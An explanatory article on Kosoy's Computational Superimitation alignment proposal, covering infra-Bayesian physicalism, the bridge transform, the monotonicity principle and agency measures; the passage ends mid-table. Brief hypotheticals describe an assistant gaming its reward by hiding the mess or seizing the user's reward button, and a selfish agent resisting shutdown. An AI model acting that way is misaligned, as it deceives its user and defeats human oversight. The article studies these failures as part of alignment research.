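# Formally defining the user as an agent to anchor value learning

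## The idea and the concepts it rests on

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. One family of proposals tries to solve it by defining mathematically what makes something in the world an agent, what makes an agent the user of a particular AI, and what makes a utility function that agent's own. The AI then maximises whatever utility function meets these definitions, without anyone entering the user's values by hand or the user giving it rewards.

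The main proposal of this kind comes from Vanessa Kosoy, who leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). It is now called Computational Superimitation, or COSI, where "superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as another agent, but more effectively. The fullest description is in Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme that aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. COSI is one possible use of that theory, and Kosoy considers the case for the theory much stronger than the case for COSI. She also calls the proposal informal at this stage, and some of the steps described below are less precise than they sound.

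### Three ways to supply a goal

Suppose a woman named Ruth switches on a household assistant and tells it to do what she wants. A person would understand her, but a program needs definitions of "she" and "wants". The program receives camera images and sound, and it needs a rule for identifying which part of the world producing them is Ruth, rather than her brother or a recording of her voice. It also needs a rule for determining what Ruth, as a physical thing, wants, even when she says one thing and does another or has never considered the question.

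The designers could avoid both terms by writing out a goal such as "Keep the house clean", which does not mention Ruth. But the assistant would then give no weight to anything the goal leaves out, so it could meet the goal by throwing away her belongings. Adding more conditions would protect her only in the ways those conditions specify.

Or Ruth could press a button when she is pleased, and the assistant could learn to do whatever leads to presses. This is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical reward. Ruth's judgement replaces the list, which is an improvement. But the assistant is maximising presses, and it can also get them by hiding the mess or taking the button away from her. Ruth also can't reward or punish what she never finds out about.

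The remaining option is a description that refers to her. "The favourite dish of the woman at number 12" picks out a dish even if the speaker doesn't know which one it is, and he can find out by learning more about the woman. Similarly, the AI understands a goal of this form better as it learns more about the world, and there is no button for it to seize. The AI might still try to change her taste, so the description has to specify which period of her life it refers to. COSI refers only to the user's past. All the difficulty then lies in defining "user", because if the definition picks out the wrong thing, the AI will competently serve that instead.

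### Policies, utility functions and priors

An agent observes and acts. Its policy specifies what it does after every possible history of observations, including histories that never occur. Ruth's policy covers what she would do if the kitchen caught fire, even if it never does. A film of her whole life would therefore show only part of her policy. Kosoy lists the difficulty of knowing what a human would have done in other circumstances among the main obstacles to imitating one. COSI addresses this by treating agents as programs. A program fixes an output for every input, so an AI that has correctly identified the program has the whole policy, at least in principle.

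A utility function scores possible outcomes or histories. Say that Ruth, leaving for work, gives 10 to arriving dry with her hands free, 8 to arriving dry with an umbrella, and 0 to arriving soaked. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to hypotheses about the world before it sees any evidence. If Ruth's chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has 8. She should take it. In general, for a policy π and a utility function U over histories h,

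EU(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · U(h),

i.e. the average score of the histories that the policy might lead to, each weighted by its probability. An ideal agent in this tradition chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

The traditional advice for choosing a prior is Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses, and Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" exact. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low K, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K close to a million, because there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole list. K depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages the difference stays below a constant that is the same for every object.

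The Solomonoff prior treats each hypothesis as a program that predicts observations, and gives shorter programs more weight. A program of n bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so ten extra bits divide the weight by about 1,024. Evidence then shifts weight away from programs that predict badly. Theorists like the prior because it covers every pattern a computer could generate, but for the same reason no computer can calculate it exactly.

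Marcus Hutter's AIXI combines these parts into a model of an ideal agent, and Kosoy's agenda starts from it. AIXI holds the Solomonoff prior over environments, updates on what it observes, and follows the policy with the highest expected utility:

π* = argmax_π Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · E_ν,π[U],

where ν runs over the computable environments and E_ν,π[U] is the expected utility of policy π in environment ν. Nobody can build AIXI, since it would need unlimited computing power. Its use is as a yardstick.

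### Running the calculation backwards

AIXI takes a utility function and returns behaviour. To learn what Ruth wants, an AI has to do the reverse and infer a utility function from her behaviour. The usual technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and searches for a reward function under which the actions make sense. For example, a commuter who takes the longer road along the river every morning, though she knows the short one, presumably values the river.

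The inference depends on what we assume about beliefs, because behaviour comes from utilities and beliefs together. Suppose Ruth takes her umbrella on a sunny morning. Two explanations fit her choice. She may think rain has a 30% chance and mind a soaking as much as in the example above. Or she may think rain has a 5% chance, in which case her choice makes sense only if a soaking scores below −30.

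Kosoy also sees a difference in ambition. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes work on inverse reinforcement learning as usually aiming for behaviour as good as the demonstrator's, or better only because it is less noisy, whereas superimitation aims to pursue the demonstrator's goals significantly better than the demonstrator can. Errors in the inferred utility function therefore matter more. A slightly wrong function does limited harm in a program that mostly copies what people already do, but a much stronger optimiser will find the cases where the wrong function and the right one differ.

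The usual technique also relies on the researcher to tell the program who the demonstrator is and what counts as an action, such as changing certain joint angles or turning a steering wheel. COSI isn't given this information, so it must find the demonstrator within the AI's own model of the world. That model must therefore be able to represent a second agent.

### The trouble with AIXI's point of view

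AIXI is a Cartesian agent, i.e. one that stands outside the world and exchanges actions and observations with it through fixed channels. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the AI's past actions and observations and predicts its next observation. Anything else in the world appears only as part of the program's internal workings, which have no defined meaning in the theory.

One effect is that AIXI measures simplicity in an odd way. A physicist calls a theory simple when the equations for its particles or fields are short, but AIXI counts the bits needed to generate its own sensor readings. Kosoy compares this to writing physics as equations for the colour of each point on somebody's retina, which would be extremely complicated. A realistic hypothesis needs extra bits to specify where in the universe AIXI's camera is, while a hypothesis in which the universe revolves around the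 camera may need fewer. Kosoy calls this "cartesian privilege" and considers it a defect of the theory, apart from any concern about users.

Finding Ruth is even harder, because a program that predicts the sounds at the assistant's microphone might contain a detailed model of her or just a large table of sound patterns. If both versions predict the same sounds, AIXI can't tell them apart. Ruth's policy and utility function also refer to what she sees and does, and the AI's list of its own actions and observations includes neither. Different agents have different observation spaces, and Kosoy points out that no natural prior covers all of them jointly. Without one, she argues, it is impossible even to talk about two agents having "aligned" preferences. Many human values also concern things the person never observes, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria, which is Kosoy's example.

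An agent may also be unable to include another reasoner in its hypotheses. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains a second AIXI. Weaker agents run into a similar problem. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the calculation never ends. Game theorists call this the "grain of truth" problem. It matters here because the user of an AI will certainly be thinking about the AI.

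Kosoy favours replacing AIXI with a framework that gives every hypothesis the same vocabulary. A human-detector added to AIXI would instead have to recognise humans inside hypotheses that are programs with no common vocabulary. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Alexander Appel state hypotheses about computations and physical states together, with no privileged observer. The name refers to infra-Bayesianism, a variant of probability theory for agents whose hypotheses leave some matters entirely open. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations a given universe executes. Since an agent is a kind of computation, both the AI and Ruth can appear in the result, on equal terms.

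### The procedure in five steps

With hypotheses of this kind, the definition of the AI's goal goes as follows.

1. List the computations. For each hypothesis in the prior, the bridge transform gives the programs that the world runs if the hypothesis is true.
2. Find the agents. An agency measure, a number saying how far a policy is better explained as pursuing a goal than as an arbitrary rule, separates agents from the other programs.
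3. Find the user. The user is the agent with the right causal relation to the AI, e.g. a person in the same room who can read everything on its screen and whom it can watch through a camera. If no agent fits, or several do, the AI discards the hypothesis.
4. Infer the utility function. The AI looks for the function that the user's policy pursues, with a penalty for contrived functions that take a long description.
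5. Choose a policy. The AI takes the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, and within each hypothesis it counts the utility of that hypothesis's own user.

The last step treats ignorance about the user's values like any other ignorance about the world. Suppose the assistant gives 70% to a hypothesis in which Ruth scores coffee at 10 and tea at 4, and 30% to one in which she scores coffee at 0 and tea at 10. Serving coffee has an expected utility of 7, and serving tea has 5.8. Asking her first has 9, if she answers truthfully and the interruption lowers her score by one point in either case. So the assistant asks, even though nobody gave it a rule about asking. Once it knows the answer, it stops asking because a second question would gain nothing.

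A utility function inferred from choices has no natural unit, so the sum in step 5 needs a rule that puts the different hypothetical users on a common scale. In the example, multiplying all of Ruth's scores in the second hypothesis by ten would not change her preferences in that hypothesis, since she would still make the same choices. But tea would then have an expected utility of 32.8 against 7 for coffee, and an assistant that could not ask would serve tea to a woman who probably wants coffee. Kosoy presents the five-step version as the simplest one and doubts, for other reasons, that the plain sum is the best way to combine the users' preferences. She suggests a bargaining procedure between the possible users instead.

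Kosoy is explicit that these steps specify the function to optimise and leave open how a machine would optimise it. No machine could carry them out directly, because it would have to go through every hypothesis in a universal prior and list the programs that each universe runs. For comparison, "the shortest route that visits these fifty towns" is a clear definition, and a delivery firm can find a good route without comparing all the possible ones. Kosoy compares this to learning algorithms for small, well-behaved environments, which approach the performance of an ideal Bayesian reasoner without tracking each hypothesis separately. She hopes a practical algorithm can approach COSI's performance in the same way, and says that its details are currently unknown.

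So the fact that step 1 can't be carried out literally is no objection to the definition. It would be a serious objection if every feasible approximation lost the properties that made the definition attractive, for instance if a fast approximate search for "the user" often picked the wrong agent. An AI that is slightly wrong about whom it works for might do much more damage than a delivery firm that wastes some petrol on a slightly long route, and there is not yet a theorem about how the AI's errors would behave.

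### History and names

Kosoy had the core idea before she had a theory in which to state it. In early forum comments about extracting a utility function from human behaviour, she hoped to define a measure of how intelligent an agent is relative to a given utility function. One could then look for the utility function on which a particular human scores well. She expected this to divide behaviour into a rational and an irrational part, because people who notice a bias in themselves tend to say they did something stupid rather than conclude that they have no idea what they want.

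The first full statement of the learning-theoretic agenda followed in 2018. The physicalism article appeared on 30 November 2021, according to Kosoy's list of posts. It supplied two tools that the early comments lacked, a way to find which programs a universe runs and a way to evaluate a program as an agent. Kosoy then combined them in a protocol called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from ever existing. Under PreDCA, the AI would look for all its precursors, pick out the humans among them, and follow a combination of the humans' utility functions.

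By 19 April 2023, when Kosoy published the overview, PreDCA had become Physicalist Superimitation (PSI). The overview assumed a single user for simplicity. Kosoy wrote there that the research had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole endeavour, but that most of the work still lay ahead. According to notes she added later, infra-Bayesian physicalism is now called formal computational realism (FCR), and Physicalist Superimitation is Computational Superimitation. Older documents keep the older names. For example, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request to hire a third researcher at CORAL, Kosoy lists Physicalist Superimitation as "one candidate approach" to a protocol whose efficacy the group might one day prove.

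## Stating which computations a world contains

COSI treats Ruth as a program that takes the history of what she has seen and done as input and outputs her next action. So before the AI can look for her, it needs a rule for deciding when a physical world runs a given program. Even a complete physical description of her house wouldn't include that rule.

### Why a free choice of mapping fails

If we say that a world runs a program whenever any mapping turns the world's successive physical states into the program's successive states, the definition lets in every program. Engineers use such a mapping when they read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0, but the definition also allows arbitrary ones. Suppose a rock in Ruth's garden warms from 11 to 12, 13 and 14 degrees during a morning. If we map those temperatures to 0, 1, 2 and 3, the rock counts as running a counter. If we map them to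 the first four positions of a chess game, it counts as playing chess. With a finer thermometer and a much longer table, we could pair each moment of the rock's day with a moment of Ruth's thinking, and the rock would count as running Ruth's mind. But whoever wrote the table would already have to know everything she thought, because the rock would supply only a series of different states.

FCR uses a different test, which Kosoy states informally in an interview with Daniel Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A universe runs a program if the universe would look different if the program's output were different. The rock would warm up in the same way whatever Ruth's program returned, so it doesn't run her program. A calculator given 7 × 9 does run the multiplication, because if the product were 64, the display would show 64.

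The product can't be 64, so to apply the test, the AI needs hypotheses that leave the outputs of programs undetermined but specify how the physical world depends on them. FCR gets these from infra-Bayesianism.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis. The agent has no opinion about which distribution in the set is right. It judges each action by the distribution under which that action does worst, and chooses the action whose worst case is best.

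Suppose Ruth knows only that the chance of rain is somewhere between 0 and 30%. If she used the average, 15%, leaving her umbrella at home would have an expected utility of 8.5, against 8 for taking it. Under the worst-case rule, she uses 30%, which lowers the expected utility of leaving it to 7, so she takes it.

Kosoy and Appel write the rule with losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. For a hypothesis Θ and a loss function L, the worst-case expected loss is

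Θ(L) = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x) · L(x),

and the agent makes this number as small as it can. The weights in θ may add up to less than one. The set Θ must be closed and convex (it contains all mixtures of its members), and if it contains θ, it must also contain everything obtained by lowering θ's weights. These conditions are mostly technical, but the last one does some work below.

Kosoy uses an example to show why an agent should not simply average over the set. The agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern it could learn, but it doesn't know what determines the bits on odd days. Suppose it treats the odd-day bits as tosses of a fair coin, when two thirds of them are 0. Kosoy says this error can stop it from finding the right pattern for the even days. If its hypothesis is instead a set that allows anything on the odd days, the set includes the true environment,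 and the agent gets at least the expected utility that the set guarantees.

The agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, and it still has an ordinary prior over many hypotheses, so the rule is less pessimistic than it sounds. For example, some hypotheses put a low upper limit on the chance that the agent will have a stroke in the next few seconds, so it needn't plan as though it will have one.

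### The bridge transform

Let R be a set of programs and Σ the set of their possible outputs. The space Γ = Σᴿ contains every table that lists one output for each program. One table lists 63 for "7 × 9" and another lists 64. Only one table is correct for every program, and the agent doesn't know which. With two programs that each output one bit, Γ has four elements: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The tables can also list outputs for programs that never halt, since no evidence could contradict those outputs.

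The space Φ contains the possible physical states, each of which is a whole history of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis may describe the world as quantum fields and another as tennis balls. The hypothesis, Θ, is a set of weightings over pairs from Γ × Φ. For the calculator, Θ allows the pair "product 63, display 63" and the pair "product 64, display 64", but not "product 63, display 64".

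The bridge transform adds a third variable, α, which is a subset of Γ (an element of 2^Γ). It contains the tables that the physical facts leave open. If all the tables in α agree on a program's output, the world runs that program. With the two one-bit programs, α = {10, 11} means that the world runs the first program, which outputs 1, and doesn't run the second. If α = {01, 10}, the physical facts determine that the two outputs differ but not what either output is, so a list of the programs the world runs would omit some of the information in α.

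Br(Θ) is the set of all weightings θ over triples (y, α, x), with y in Γ and x in Φ, that meet two conditions.

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y ∈ α.
2. For every function s: Γ → Γ, pr[χ · (s × id × id)∗θ] ∈ Θ.

In the second condition, (s × id × id)∗ replaces each table y with s(y) and leaves α and x unchanged. The factor χ deletes the cases where s(y) is no longer in α, because it is 0 there and 1 elsewhere. Finally, pr drops α, and Θ must contain the resulting weighting over pairs.

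If the physical facts don't rule out a table, we must be able to swap that table in without changing those facts and still have a situation that the hypothesis allows.

### One program and one register

Suppose a world has one program r, which outputs 0 or 1, and one register, which shows 0 or 1. Then Γ and Φ are both {0, 1}. The world runs r if α is {0} or {1}, but not if α is {0, 1}.

Suppose the register copies the output of r. The hypothesis Θ then allows the output-register pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), in any proportion. To test whether this world could fail to run r, suppose the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) has some weight and s sends both outputs to 1. The triple becomes (1, {0, 1}, 0), which survives because 1 is in {0, 1}. Dropping α leaves the pair (1, 0), in which the register shows 0 when the output is 1. Θ rules this pair out, so the triple fails. By symmetry, (1, {0, 1}, 1) fails too.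 The triple (0, {0}, 0) passes. The same s turns it into (1, {0}, 0), which we delete because 1 is not in {0}, and Θ allows the zero weight that remains. If s leaves 0 in place, we get (0, 0), which Θ also allows. The only triples that pass are (0, {0}, 0) and (1, {1}, 1), so the world certainly runs r.

If the register shows 0 whatever r outputs, the hypothesis allows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The triple (0, {0, 1}, 0) then passes, because changing the output to 1 gives (1, 0), which the hypothesis allows, so the world may not run r. But (0, {0}, 0) also passes, for the same reason as before. The transform therefore leaves open whether this world runs r, although one would have expected a definite no.

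Most real devices fall in between. Suppose the register copies the output correctly 90% of the time. Kosoy and Appel prove that with one program of this kind, the minimum probability that the world runs it is d, the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states, one for each output. Here d = 0.8, so the world runs r with probability at least 0.8. This makes sense because the register behaves just like one that copies the output 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin.

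The example also shows why FCR needs sets of distributions. Suppose we replace total ignorance about the output with an ordinary fifty-fifty distribution for the register that always shows 0, with weight ½ on each of (0, 0) and (1, 0). Suppose also that a distribution over triples puts weight p on (0, {0, 1}, 0). If s sends both outputs to 1, it moves p onto (1, 0), which already has its full ½. The total is then too high unless p is zero, and the same holds for the weight on (1, {0, 1}, 0). The register would therefore count as running r for certain, although it ignores r completely, which is the same problem as with the rock.

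A similar thing happens if the agent already knows the output. A hypothesis that takes a fact about programs for granted always implies that the world realises that fact. Kosoy says that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is roughly always yes. So what a world runs can seem to depend on who is asking. As a partial answer, Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent who has learned the fact is part of the world, so the world now contains a record of it. COSI needs the user and the AI to agree on what the world runs, and it is still a conjecture that they would.

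### Finding oneself, and caring about programs

An agent that knows its own source code can use the transform to locate itself. In Kosoy's example, an agent wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers its own program with "red room" as the input and "raise the left hand" or "raise the right hand" as the output. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, then the world runs the agent on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. The agent needs no separate rule to connect particles to camera pixels. The same test applies to Ruth's program, so she and the AI can appear in one list.

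The list doesn't record how many copies of a program are running. Kosoy defends this with cases in which copies become harder to count. Two servers running the same AI in different rooms look like two copies. This is less clear if the servers are side by side, and even less clear if a single machine computes every byte twice to guard against errors. In FCR, a world either runs a program on a given history or doesn't, perhaps with some probability. It also doesn't matter where the program runs, so if the assistant predicted Ruth by simulating her in full detail, the world would be running Ruth inside the assistant.

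Preferences are also defined over computations. An FCR agent's loss L(y, α) depends only on what programs output and on which of those facts the world realises. An agent that wants diamonds must pick a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and then prefer that the world run computations that follow a diamond-filled world under that theory. To this agent, a simulated diamond is as good as a real one. Some people will find that absurd, but defining preferences this way gives Ruth and the AI loss functions over the same domain, and these can be about things that neither of them ever observes.

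To evaluate a policy, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states, and mixes the results using its prior. It then keeps only the cases in which its program acts as the policy prescribes and takes the worst-case expected loss over the remaining cases. Kosoy and Appel make the agent responsible for its action after a given history only if the world also ran its program at every earlier point in that history and the computer it relies on worked correctly. Otherwise the agent would be responsible for simulated copies that start with false memories, so it could never trust its own memory and therefore couldn't learn.

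### The monotonicity principle

An FCR agent can be certain that a world runs a program, but it can never be certain that a world doesn't. Even the register that always shows 0 might be running r. If a triple passes the test, it still passes when α is made smaller, as long as y stays in α. More of the replacements then leave α, so the second condition deletes more and the remaining weights cannot increase. Since Θ contains everything lower than its members, the new triple passes too.

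Suppose the register shows the output of r if a hidden coin lands heads, and the opposite if it lands tails. A description of only the register makes 0 and 1 equally likely whatever r outputs, so nothing suggests that the world runs r. But if the description includes the coin, the coin and the register together determine the output of r, and the world does run r. Any description may leave out a hidden coin like this. When an agent moves to a more detailed description, Kosoy and Appel want it to narrow down its earlier possibilities and never find something it had ruled out.

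This causes a problem when combined with worst-case reasoning. Suppose r simulates someone in agony, and the agent assigns a loss of 10 if r runs and 0 if it doesn't. In the copying world r runs, so the loss is 10. In the other world r might be running, so the worst-case loss is also 10, and the agent has no reason to prefer that world. If r instead simulates a pleasant life, with a loss of 0 if it runs and 10 if it doesn't, the loss is 0 in the copying world and the worst-case loss is 10 in the other. The agent will therefore make some effort to get r running.

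This is the monotonicity principle. Whatever loss function we write down, the agent behaves as though

L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′) whenever α ⊆ α′,

i.e. as though realising more facts about programs never made things worse. Kosoy and Appel prove that replacing any loss function by the nearest one with this property leaves every worst-case expectation unchanged.

So the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and adding another world, however bad, never makes the outcome worse. An agent that cares only about its own experience must rank death below any other fate, and if several copies of it exist, only the best-off copy counts. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept being shut down.

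Ruth would rather that a child with malaria didn't suffer, and if the suffering is a computation, she wants the world not to run it. An FCR agent can favour running the computations of healthy children, but it can't count running those of a suffering child as bad.

Kosoy and Appel listed several possible responses to this problem in 2021. They thought the most plausible was that people are not physicalists, so the theory needs an extension for agents who aren't. Another was that the formalism is wrong. A third was that someone who prefers death to a terrible life may, deep down, give some weight to an afterlife, because nobody has ever observed their own death to be final. The last was to accept the consequences. They also argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI with a monotonic version of Ruth's values goes wrong when it must choose between the end of everything and something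 worse, a choice it would face only after much else had gone wrong. The risk is greater with several users, because the AI might give each of them a separate world and ignore what Alice's world does to a simulated Bob. About a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism, and said that every solution she knew of meant accepting something philosophically strange.

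*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that infra-Bayesianism itself, not just FCR, has a significant flaw, because any infra-Bayesian agent ends up acting as if no event had negative value, given some reasonable extra assumptions. If that is right, changing the bridge transform removes only one of the ways this behavior can arise.

### The repair and its price

Kosoy later found a way to change the transform and first described the change in a short-form forum post. Marcus Ogren wrote it up in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025), where he credits her with all of the mathematics.

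Ogren calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform and defines a conservative one. The conservative transform starts from Br(Θ) and keeps only the weightings in which α is as large as possible, meaning that the world runs only what the hypothesis forces it to run. It then applies the replacements s to these weightings, deletes what falls outside α as before, and adds the mixtures and lower weightings that the definition of a hypothesis requires. For the register worlds, this gives the following results.

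| World | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Register copies r's output | Runs r | Runs r |
| Register copies it 90% of the time | Runs r with probability at least 0.8 | Runs r with probability 0.8 |
| Register always shows 0 | May or may not run r | Doesn't run r |
| Hidden coin scrambles the register, coin not in the description | May or may not run r | Doesn't run r |
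| The same world, coin included | Runs r | Runs r |

In the third row, the agent that hates r now gets a loss of 0 in the world where the register always shows 0 and 10 in the copying world, so it chooses correctly. Ogren shows that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis that meets two basic conditions: the hypothesis must always leave the right table open, and it can't settle a program's output without implying that the world runs the program. Hypotheses under which certain programs aren't running meet both conditions. Selfish agents with several copies no longer have to care only about the luckiest copy.

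The last two rows show a drawback of the repair. An agent that hasn't thought of the coin is certain that the world doesn't run r, but finds that it does when it describes the same world in more detail. Ogren gives an even simpler case, in which an agent that knows nothing about how programs and physics are related is certain that they are unconnected. If it then learns the output of one program, it has to accept a possibility that it had excluded.

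Kosoy and Appel had already considered a similar fix in 2021, which was to keep only the largest α. They called it a "cheap way" out and rejected it because it broke the fit between coarse and detailed descriptions, which they expected would damage the agent's ability to learn. The conservative transform is a more careful version of the same idea and has the same problem. It gives Ruth back her preferences, but an AI with a crude model of the world may now be certain that something is absent when it has only failed to look closely enough. This is a real drawback for a procedure that starts by listing the programs in the world. Using the transform is probably still better than leaving it out, since an AI that can't object to suffering would serve almost anyone badly.

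### Other criticism, and the replies

The second condition in the definition tests every function from Γ to Γ, including functions that scramble the outputs of unrelated programs. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that this "doesn't feel fully principled". Its results mostly rely on a weaker fact, that for any two tables some function maps the first to the second, so they might survive a better definition. Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties. One is that if nothing in the world simulates the agent, FCR gives each policy the same expected loss as the older Cartesian theory.

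Quantum mechanics is a harder check, and it matters because Ruth lives in a quantum world. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she believed she could prove that the bridge transform reproduces all the normal predictions. Her hypothesis uses the standard formula (the Born rule) to fix the probabilities for each measurable quantity separately, and leaves the correlations between quantities unspecified. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works this out, with the original transform, for a small model of an agent that writes its observations on a memory tape. The article gives a counterexample to the exact claim, in which the probability that no copy of the agent observes a given history differs from the textbook value. But a weaker theorem holds. The worst case, in which no copy of the agent observes an event, has a probability close to one if textbook theory makes the event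 very unlikely, and close to zero if textbook theory makes it very likely.

The broadest criticism comes from a mostly critical 2023 review of infra-Bayesianism by a mathematician who had studied the theory for three months during a research fellowship. The reviewer found many definitions and some conjectures, but very few proven properties that infra-Bayesian agents have and AIXI lacks. He or she advised newcomers to try inventing their own framework before studying this one. The reviewer added that only about two people had worked on the theory, for a few years, and that Kosoy seemed to agree that there was no strong evidence yet that it would be especially fruitful.

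The same review questions whether FCR makes the true hypothesis simple. The laws of physics may be short, but an FCR hypothesis must also include beliefs about what programs output and how those outputs are tied to physical events. Kosoy replies that every agent needs beliefs about calculations it hasn't done, so AIXI has no advantage here, and FCR still saves the bits that AIXI needs to specify where its camera is. This seems right as a comparison with AIXI, but it doesn't show that the hypotheses are short enough to learn quickly.

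The reviewer also doubts that ideal agents are a good guide to real ones. Napoleon had goals and changed his mind when he got new information, but a better theory of rational choice wouldn't have helped the British generals predict him. Kosoy hopes that people will build powerful AI on principles they understand, or will understand deep learning well enough to see what ideal it approximates. The reviewer expects training methods that nobody understands to produce powerful AI first. The objection is stronger against using FCR to forecast how AI systems will think than against using it to state a goal. COSI mainly uses FCR to state a goal, but that goal is of little use unless somebody can build a system that represents the world in roughly FCR's terms.

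Kosoy and Appel proved no bounds on how much an FCR agent loses while it learns. Kosoy told Filan that the simplest kind of bound she thought possible would apply when a harmless experiment could reveal which world the agent is in. The agent should then do as well as if it had known from the start. In 2025, Ogren still called the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest hole in the framework. Until that connection is made, nobody can say whether the conservative transform harms learning as Kosoy and Appel expected, or whether an AI that starts out ignorant would ever learn that its world runs Ruth.

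## Telling agents from other computations

If the AI has the right hypothesis about its world, the bridge transform puts Ruth on the list of programs that the world runs. But the list also contains the control program in her thermostat, the multiplication in her calculator and a vast number of other programs. The multiplication is easy to exclude, because an agent must have a policy and the multiplication observes nothing. The thermostat passes this test, since it takes a temperature and returns "heat" or "don't heat". So the AI needs a number that is high for Ruth and low for the thermostat, and the number's definition can't depend on already knowing either one's goals.

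### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as, in essence, the quantity that AIXI maximises, i.e. expected utility under the Solomonoff prior:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · E_ν,π[U].

AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score, and Υ(π) measures how close any other policy comes. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives two reasons why this isn't enough to pick out agents.

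One problem is that the score depends on the choice of universal machine, which amounts to the programming language in which we measure program length. Suppose that translating a program from one language into another adds at most ten bits, far fewer than real translations take. Ten bits hardly change a K of a million, but they can divide an environment's weight in the Solomonoff prior by 1,024. If a policy scores 0.9 out of 1 in the first language, we can infer only that it scores at least about 0.0009 in the second.

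*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how much the choice of language matters for AIXI. AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but generally not of actions it never takes. If the chosen language gives a lot of weight to a hypothesis in which leaving the room is fatal, AIXI may never leave, and so never find out that the corridor is safe. The article concludes that without further assumptions about the universal machine, we can't say that AIXI succeeds at every sequence prediction task, or at every problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Yet the AIXI that never leaves the room still has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence if we measure it in its own language.

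Kosoy's other objection is that the measure needs a utility function supplied from outside. Legg and Hutter treat the reward as one of the agent's observations. Ruth observes no such reward, and her utility function is what the AI is trying to learn.

If each policy can have whichever utility function suits it best, then everything is a perfect agent, because for any policy there is a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. For example, the rock in Ruth's garden is optimal under a utility function that rewards behaving exactly as that rock does.

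### Ranking a policy against random ones

The measure g, from Kosoy and Appel's 2021 article, deals with the arbitrary scale of the Legg–Hutter score. It asks how likely a randomly drawn policy is to do at least as well as the policy under test:

g(π) = −log₂ Pr(π′ does at least as well as π by U),

where π′ is the random policy and "does at least as well" compares expected utilities under some prior over environments.

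Suppose Ruth's policy covers ten situations, with two possible actions in each. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies, and we treat them as equally likely. If 4 of them (including hers) do at least as well as hers, the probability is 4/1,024 and g is 8 bits. We would have to draw 256 policies at random, on average, to find one at least as good. If 512 do at least as well, g is 1 bit, which is what we'd expect from somebody who had barely thought about what to do. If hers is the only one that does that well, g is 10 bits.

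Only the ranking counts, so multiplying all of Ruth's utilities by ten changes nothing. The maximum of 10 bits comes from drawing all policies with equal probability. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing them from a simplicity prior instead. Each policy then has its own upper limit rather than a shared one. The probability of drawing π is about 2^(−K(π)), where K(π) is the fewest bits that can describe π, so g(π) can't be much more than K(π). For example, a policy that takes twelve bits to describe can't have fifty bits of intelligence.

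The version for FCR works on a program's source code. It replaces expected utility with FCR's worst-case expected loss, and counts the random policies whose loss would be no higher than that of the program's own policy. FCR has no obvious counterpart of AIXI, because the measure applies only to computable programs, and attempts to extend it to an ideal agent end in a circular definition that may have no solution. However, Kosoy and Appel expected programs with arbitrarily high finite scores to exist, though they left the proof as an open problem. Such a program would read its own source code and search through all the policies until it found one within a small margin of the best.

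None of this supplies the utility function. If U rewards a room temperature near 20 degrees, the thermostat might be among the best of the 1,024 policies and score near the maximum on g. The score measures how well a policy serves a given goal, but the AI also needs to determine whether attributing that goal to a system helps explain its behavior.

### Charging for the explanation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, ADAM, which searches over all possible goals and subtracts a charge for the complexity of the goal it uses. An explanation of a policy π now has two parts. U is a computable utility function with values between 0 and 1. M is a universal machine, whose Solomonoff prior stands for the agent's beliefs, since a language in which "it will rain" is short gives rain a high prior probability. A reference machine, which we choose once,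 measures the complexity of everything, including M. Then

ADAM(π) = sup over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by U, given the beliefs M. (The supremum, "sup", is the maximum, or the value that the bracket approaches if it never reaches one.)

The first term is the length of the simplest policy that would serve the supposed goal as well as π does. It is large if no simple policy can match π. K(U, M) is the length of the explanation. The following examples are invented and leave out small constants.

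| Policy | Explanation | Simplest policy that does as well | Length of explanation | Difference |
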